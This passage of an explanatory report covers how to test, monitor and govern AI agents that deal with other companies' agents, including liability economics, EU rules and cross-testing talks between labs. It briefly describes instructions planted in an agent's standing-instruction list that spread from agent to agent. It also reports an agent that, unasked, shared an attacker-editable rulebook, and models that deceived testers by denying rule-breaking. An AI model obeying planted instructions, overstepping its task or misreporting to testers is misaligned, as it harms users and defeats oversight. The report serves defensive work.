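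Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. A log of whom they buy from, how often and at what price would be valuable to competitors, and sharing current prices could help sellers collude. An independent body could collect the records and, after a delay, publish only aggregate figures, for example that 3% of sellers had changed their terms after a buyer accepted. A developer can use that figure to build a test partner without knowing which sellers were responsible. In a market with four sellers, even an aggregate figure may reveal too much, so the body might have to combine data from several markets.

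Undeclared agents are harder to deal with, because a monitor that relies on registration will miss operators with something to hide. Some companies don't know which agents run on their machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for such agents that can use configuration files, which remain when an agent is switched off, and groups of related processes, which appear when it is running. The evaluated version read configuration files only in the user's profile, so it missed tool servers that users had declared in individual project folders.

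A monitor can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose a search of configuration files finds 60 agents, a search of running processes finds 50, and 30 appear in both. If the methods are independent, the estimated total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the searches found 80 different agents, so about 20 remain undetected. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if agents that escape one search also tend to escape the other, which is likely when somebody is hiding them.

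A marketplace can act more directly by refusing payments from any agent without an identifier. It would still miss agents that only read and post, but it would know about those that can take a buyer's money. An operator could still pass off an agent as a person, so the marketplace would have to apply similar identity checks to people.

### From an observed partner to a retest

When monitoring reveals a new kind of partner, the developer can recreate it as a test partner. For the forged delivery notices, the developer would record what information the seller had, what it sent and when the agent paid, then build a test seller that behaves the same way. Other test partners could be based on the 74 classes of malicious behaviour that *No Agent's Land* identified on Moltbook. Developers could share test partners in a library, so that others can test against them before their own agents meet similar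 partners. After repairing the agent, the developer should test it against variations of the new partner and search for new attacks, since even the hardened Go programs lost to new adversaries.

The developer also needs to update its estimates of how common each type of seller is. With only cooperative and malicious sellers, the trusting agent had a better expected score than the guarded one until the malicious share reached about 14%. If monitoring finds 12 malicious sellers in a random sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 20%, so the developer doesn't yet know which agent is better. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because malicious sellers have a reason to seek out trusting buyers, and some may leave when the deployer switches to a guarded agent.

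A deployer should decide in advance which results will trigger a retest. Suppose tests supported a failure rate of at most 1%, and the agent makes 1,000 purchases a month. If the true rate is exactly 1% and failures are independent, the agent would have 20 or more failures in about 0.3% of months. A deployer that retests whenever it sees 20 failures in a month would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the true rate rose to 2%, this rule would trigger a retest in about half of all months, and at 3%, in nearly all of them.

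After an alarm, the developer can rerun the original test. If the agent now fails with the old partners, something in the agent or its tools has probably changed. If it still passes, the cause is more likely to be a new mix of partners, partners that have adapted, or some other change in the marketplace. The results for each partner type help to distinguish these causes.

Waiting for failures to accumulate is too slow when the harm is severe. One confirmed leak of medical records should be enough to suspend the agent's access to them, whatever its average failure rate. For smaller losses, the deployer can lower the agent's spending limit while it investigates and withdraw the agent only if a retest confirms the problem.

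### Harms that happen too fast

Monitoring works best against harms that build up slowly, such as gradual overcharging or the nine-day exchange of messages. It can do little for the first victim of a sudden harm. In a follow-up to their trial, Shapira and colleagues had an agent send its contacts a false accusation against an invented person. Within minutes, recipients were asking about the message. A monitor that noticed it at once could have warned them, but only after they had read it.

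Some attacks can also spread from agent to agent faster than people can respond. The agents in the trial ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that by default makes an agent check a list of standing instructions every 30 minutes. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that if an attacker gets an instruction onto that list, the agent treats it as its owner's. If each corrupted agent corrupted one more at every check, one agent would become 1,024 in five hours, so a daily report could come far too late. Nobody in these studies measured such a chain, but one agent in the trial, without being asked, gave another agent access to a rulebook that an attacker could edit.

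Monitoring after release can still protect people who haven't yet been harmed. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found 14 fake add-ons for OpenClaw agents on a public site within days. They posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency but infected users' computers, and one had reached the site's front page. Removing the add-ons protects people who haven't installed them yet, but not those who already have.

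For sudden harms, the deployer needs safeguards that act before anybody has analysed the data, such as a cap on how many people an agent can email in an hour. Delaying an agent's actions can also give monitoring time to work. If the company's payment system holds every first payment to a new seller for 24 hours, a warning from another buyer may arrive before the money leaves. The hold also delays first purchases from honest new suppliers by a day.

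## Who should test combinations that no single vendor can assemble

A hold on first payments protects buyers only if somebody runs the payment system, collects warnings and passes them on. Tests of agent combinations also need an organiser. These tests would benefit everyone in a market, but no developer has all the agents, and a developer that pays for a test gets only part of the benefit. Economists have studied the same problem in accidents that two parties can each help to prevent.

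### Why both sides test too little

Suppose one developer makes a popular buyer's agent and another makes a popular seller's agent. Misunderstandings between the two agents cost $100,000 a year, and each developer bears half of this through refunds and lost customers. Either developer could spend $30,000 on tests and repairs that would prevent $40,000 of the losses.

| Who tests | Cost of tests | Remaining loss | Total cost |
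|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One developer | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Both | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The total cost is lowest if both developers test. But a developer that tests spends $30,000 and saves itself only $20,000, because the rest of the saving goes to the other developer, so neither has a financial reason to test, whatever the other does. If a quarter of the loss fell on outsiders, such as people whose records leak, a developer that tests would save itself only $15,000.

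Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem is hard to solve by dividing the loss differently. If nobody can observe each team member's contribution, no rule that divides the entire joint result among the members gives all of them the right incentive. Both developers would test if each had to pay the full remaining loss, because spending $30,000 would then save each of them $40,000. But after both tested, they would together pay $40,000 for a remaining loss of $20,000, so an outsider would have to collect the difference. A marketplace could collect it through penalties, but it would then profit from failures.

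Courts have another option if they can find out who tested. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares liability rules for accidents in which both the injurer and the victim can take care. A court could make a developer that skipped a reasonable test pay the whole loss if the other developer tested, and otherwise split the loss between them. If the other developer tests, skipping the test costs $60,000, while testing costs $30,000 plus half of the remaining $20,000 loss, or $40,000 in all. If the other developer doesn't test, skipping costs $50,000 and testing costs $30,000. Testing costs less in both cases, so both developers test. But the court must also know what a reasonable test is, and nobody has settled that for agents whose future interaction partners are unknown.

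In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi asks instead who could avoid the loss most cheaply. Suppose the marketplace can add separate fields for price and tax to its order form for $25,000, which prevents $90,000 of the losses. The total cost falls to $35,000, and further tests by the developers would now cost more than they save. The marketplace bears none of the loss, so somebody has to give it a reason to add the fields. Two developers could agree to pay for the new form, but if there were 200, each would prefer to let the others pay.

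### Six candidates

The cheapest way to prevent a failure depends on the failure, so the duty to test may have to be split.

| Candidate | Can see | Can change | Can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own agent in full | The agent's model, instructions and planning | Tests that improve its product |
| Deployer | Its own deals and logs | Permissions, limits and where the agent may go | Checks on its own riskiest uses |
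| Marketplace or platform operator | Dealings between members on its platform | Admission rules, order forms and payment holds | A shared test environment, through fees |
| Protocol steward | Specifications and reported software faults | The protocol and its conformance tools | Common tools, through member contributions |
| Insurer | Claims and customers' test records | Premiums, exclusions and conditions | Tests that cost less than the claims they prevent |
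| Public institute | What companies share or the law makes them disclose | Guidance, and rules where it has legal powers | Tests that no company would profit from |

Developers have the best access for finding an agent's weaknesses and can repair it, so they are the natural choice for testing unilateral properties. They have less reason to look for joint failures that harm others, and some of these failures are profitable. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit means of communicating. A vendor whose pricing agent had this effect would please its customers. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that a shared agreement must make controls against collusion compulsory for every participant.

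*Deployers* know what is at stake in their own deals. Reid and colleagues advise them to adopt a policy on which outside agents their own agent may deal with, how much it may commit, what verification it needs and when it should withdraw. A dental practice with a booking agent can follow such a policy, but it can't run thousands of cross-play tests and may have no access to the model.

*Marketplaces* can observe both sides of a deal and make one change that protects every member. For example, Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before they commit. In the earlier example, the buyer's statement would have shown $9,000 and the seller's $10,800, and the marketplace could have stopped the sale. But a marketplace that earns a fee on each sale may prefer an easy admission test, and one that also sells its own agents could design the test to favour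 them. A marketplace also has no authority over what an agent does after following a link to another site.

A *protocol steward* can reach developers in many marketplaces. It could publish common test scenarios or define fields for price and tax. It cannot stop people from using an open protocol badly, and its members include the vendors whose products it would test. Vendors may also adopt competing standards, and Reid and colleagues note that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting their different identity systems.

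An *insurer* that covered both developers in the example would bear the entire loss, so it would gain by paying $60,000 for tests that prevent $80,000 of claims, or by requiring the tests as a condition of cover. But insurers have little claims history for agents, and a flaw in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. They can also refuse the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

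*Public institutes* can test for harm to people who aren't any vendor's customers, and companies may share attacks with them that they would not show a competitor. Most institutes have limited budgets and rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, so they can't test every product update. A pass from a government institute would also look like an official endorsement, even if the institute had tested only a few partners.

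Where a marketplace exists, its operator seems best placed to organise joint tests, provided that someone independent checks how it runs them. Developers would fix their agents, and deployers would set limits based on the results. Outside a marketplace, no organisation has the authority to admit or exclude agents. A public institute could still test common products together, but deployers would have to rely mostly on safeguards that work with any partner.

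### How European trading rules divide the work

Stock exchanges already manage interactions between programs whose owners keep them secret. Two EU regulations that took effect in January 2018 divide the testing between investment firms and trading venues, such as exchanges. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers the firms and 2017/584 the venues. The main duties, in the versions published in 2017, are:

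| Who | Duty | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Before release or a substantial update, test that the algorithm behaves as intended, works in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading | 2017/589, Article 5 |
| Firm | Test that the algorithm works correctly with the venue's system | 2017/589, Article 6 |
| Firm | Test away from live trading, and remain responsible even if somebody else provides the test environment | 2017/589, Article 7 |
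| Firm | Begin live trading within preset limits | 2017/589, Article 8 |
| Firm | Run yearly stress tests at twice the peak message and trading volumes of the last six months | 2017/589, Article 10 |
| Firm | Be able to cancel all its open orders immediately | 2017/589, Article 12 |
| Venue | Require members to run conformance tests | 2017/584, Article 9 |
| Venue | Require members to certify that they tested against disorderly trading and explain how; provide a realistic simulation that includes disorderly conditions | 2017/584, Article 10 |
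| Venue | Have capacity for at least twice the highest number of messages per second on record | 2017/584, Article 11 |
| Venue | Limit members' order rates and be able to halt trading | 2017/584, Articles 18 and 19 |

The trading venue supplies a simulation of conditions that other traders might create, and each firm tests its algorithm there without having to show it to competitors. Because real competitors may still react differently, the firm starts with small positions and the venue keeps the power to stop trading.

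An agent marketplace could copy most of this. It could provide test sellers, ask each developer to explain its tests, limit a new agent to small purchases and suspend an agent that floods the service with requests. The comparison with stock markets works best for sudden movements that affect a whole market. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which then raises its price and drives them all to the next one. Trading halts and compulsory delays could slow this cycle much as they slow a stock-market crash.

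Even in trading, tests can't replace limits on live systems. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold shares worth $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest, and some share indices briefly fell. The algorithm was carrying out the order it received, so testing it with other traders' algorithms would probably not have prevented the sale.

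The comparison with exchanges is weaker for open agent networks. An exchange accepts a small set of precisely defined messages, mainly orders and cancellations, while agents can negotiate about anything in free text. All trading on an exchange passes through its system, and Article 7 of Regulation 2017/584 requires it to check members before admitting them. An agent on the open internet may not know who its partner is, and no operator can halt all its dealings. Disorderly trading also shows up in prices and message volumes, whereas a leak of confidential data may leave no signs. An exchange can cancel a trade, but nobody can undo a leak once a stranger has read the data.

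### What present law requires

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, usually the developer. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. However, the Act gives providers no general right to test their agents with those of other companies.

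Article 25, on the value chain, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components or tools. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty probably doesn't apply to a seller's agent that a buyer's agent meets by chance, because the seller's agent is a counterparty rather than a component. A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25, for instance by adapting a general assistant to screen job applicants.

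Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is normally 15 days after they learn of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so it can cover a failure to which two agents contributed. But if each provider has only its own log, each may conclude that the other's agent caused the failure.

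An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties, including Articles 15 and 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk categories start to apply. Even then, an ordinary purchasing agent is unlikely to be high-risk. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but those duties concern the model, which is only one part of an agent.

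The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is closer to the economics of joint care. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. It must also consider when the product left its manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating its agent therefore can't rely only on the partners that existed at the first release.

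Suppose a patient's shopping agent and a pharmacy's agent misunderstand a dose and the patient is injured. If both agents are defective, Article 12 makes their manufacturers jointly liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from either one. But if the manufacturers then split the compensation equally, each bears half of the loss, as in the numerical example.

The directive would not help the company that paid too much for its servers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for business property and data. Disputes between companies will depend mostly on their contracts and national law.

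Guidance on agents goes further on testing than these laws do, but it is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends testing agents both individually and together, but it does not give deployers access to other companies' agents. In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software and data. In January 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, asked for public comments on agent security, including threats specific to multi-agent systems, but this request imposes no duty to test.

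### Proposals for shared tests

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations under a common framework should have to take part in joint tests. The framework would provide a sandbox that resembles real use, record what happens and share the results with the participants. If 20 developers each tested their agent with the other 19, they would run 380 tests, two for each pair. In a shared environment they would need only 190, and no developer would have to build imitations of its competitors' products.

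These tests are hard to design because some failures occur only when agents have conflicting goals, and developers that cooperate to pass a test may configure their agents to be more accommodating than they would be in a real sale. Reid and colleagues want a permanent environment in which agents with different principals interact over long periods. They say several initiatives are developing such environments, but allowing independent organisations to register and enter their own agents would need special arrangements. Participants would also have to decide how much competitors may learn from the logs.

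At an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes agreed on research priorities that include adversarial tests of several agents working together and secure access for independent evaluators. They judged that practices for multi-agent systems were less mature than those for, say, limiting an agent's permissions, and concluded that no single actor could make agents reliable and secure. Their priorities are a research agenda, so a government or an industry body would still have to decide who runs the tests and who pays.

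OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could make joint testing a condition of membership. Members would then no longer gain an advantage by leaving the tests to others, but the condition would not cover companies that only build on members' models, and many of the agents in a marketplace come from these companies.

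### The OpenAI–Anthropic talks

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that the two companies had discussed testing each other's models. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that the companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement early that year. Each company would have access to the other's commercial models through the usual programming interface, and neither would keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the proposal excluded unreleased models.

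Accounts of the outcome differ. SBS reports that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had finalized the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relies on another outlet's summary of the reporting. The companies may plausibly have abandoned the deal, but this is unconfirmed, and there is no good evidence that they signed it.

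Even a signed agreement would not have filled the gap in joint testing. Under the reported terms, each company would have looked for faults in the other's models one at a time. Mint reports that in similar tests in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous requests. These findings are useful for understanding a possible partner, but they don't show what happens when agents built on the two companies' models negotiate with each other. The new proposal also covered only commercial models, so it would not have tested models before release.

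At a conference in mid-September, Elon Musk proposed that the leading American laboratories and three or four Chinese ones run their own tests on each other's models, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He said that his competitors had not accepted the idea. The tests would have covered models before release, but they too would have examined each model on its own.

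Ehsan gives several reasons why rivals might refuse joint tests. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A rival's written warning can also become evidence in court if the company releases the model anyway, which gives companies a reason to avoid testing. The negligence rule in the numerical example encourages testing, because a developer pays more if it skipped a reasonable test. A law requiring joint tests would remove the advantage of not knowing about a problem. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could make it harder for others to enter the market while doing little to improve safety.

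Competition law is also a concern, though perhaps a smaller one than the companies fear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that cooperation between leading laboratories could break antitrust law, and SBS reports that subscribers filed a class action on 20 September over his call to slow development together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says current and former American officials doubt that safety work needs a special exemption. It cites a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but not prices, output or business plans. Companies that jointly test sellers' agents could follow the same principle by using invented prices and sharing only descriptions of the failures.

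OpenAI has since given outsiders more access to its systems. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. The author welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

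Assessors that don't sell competing models avoid some of the problems of testing by a rival. If Anthropic and other developers gave the same assessor similar access, it could run their unreleased agents against each other without showing any developer another's product. The contracts would have to let the assessor keep the combined logs long enough to trace a failure, and would have to specify which developer must fix it.
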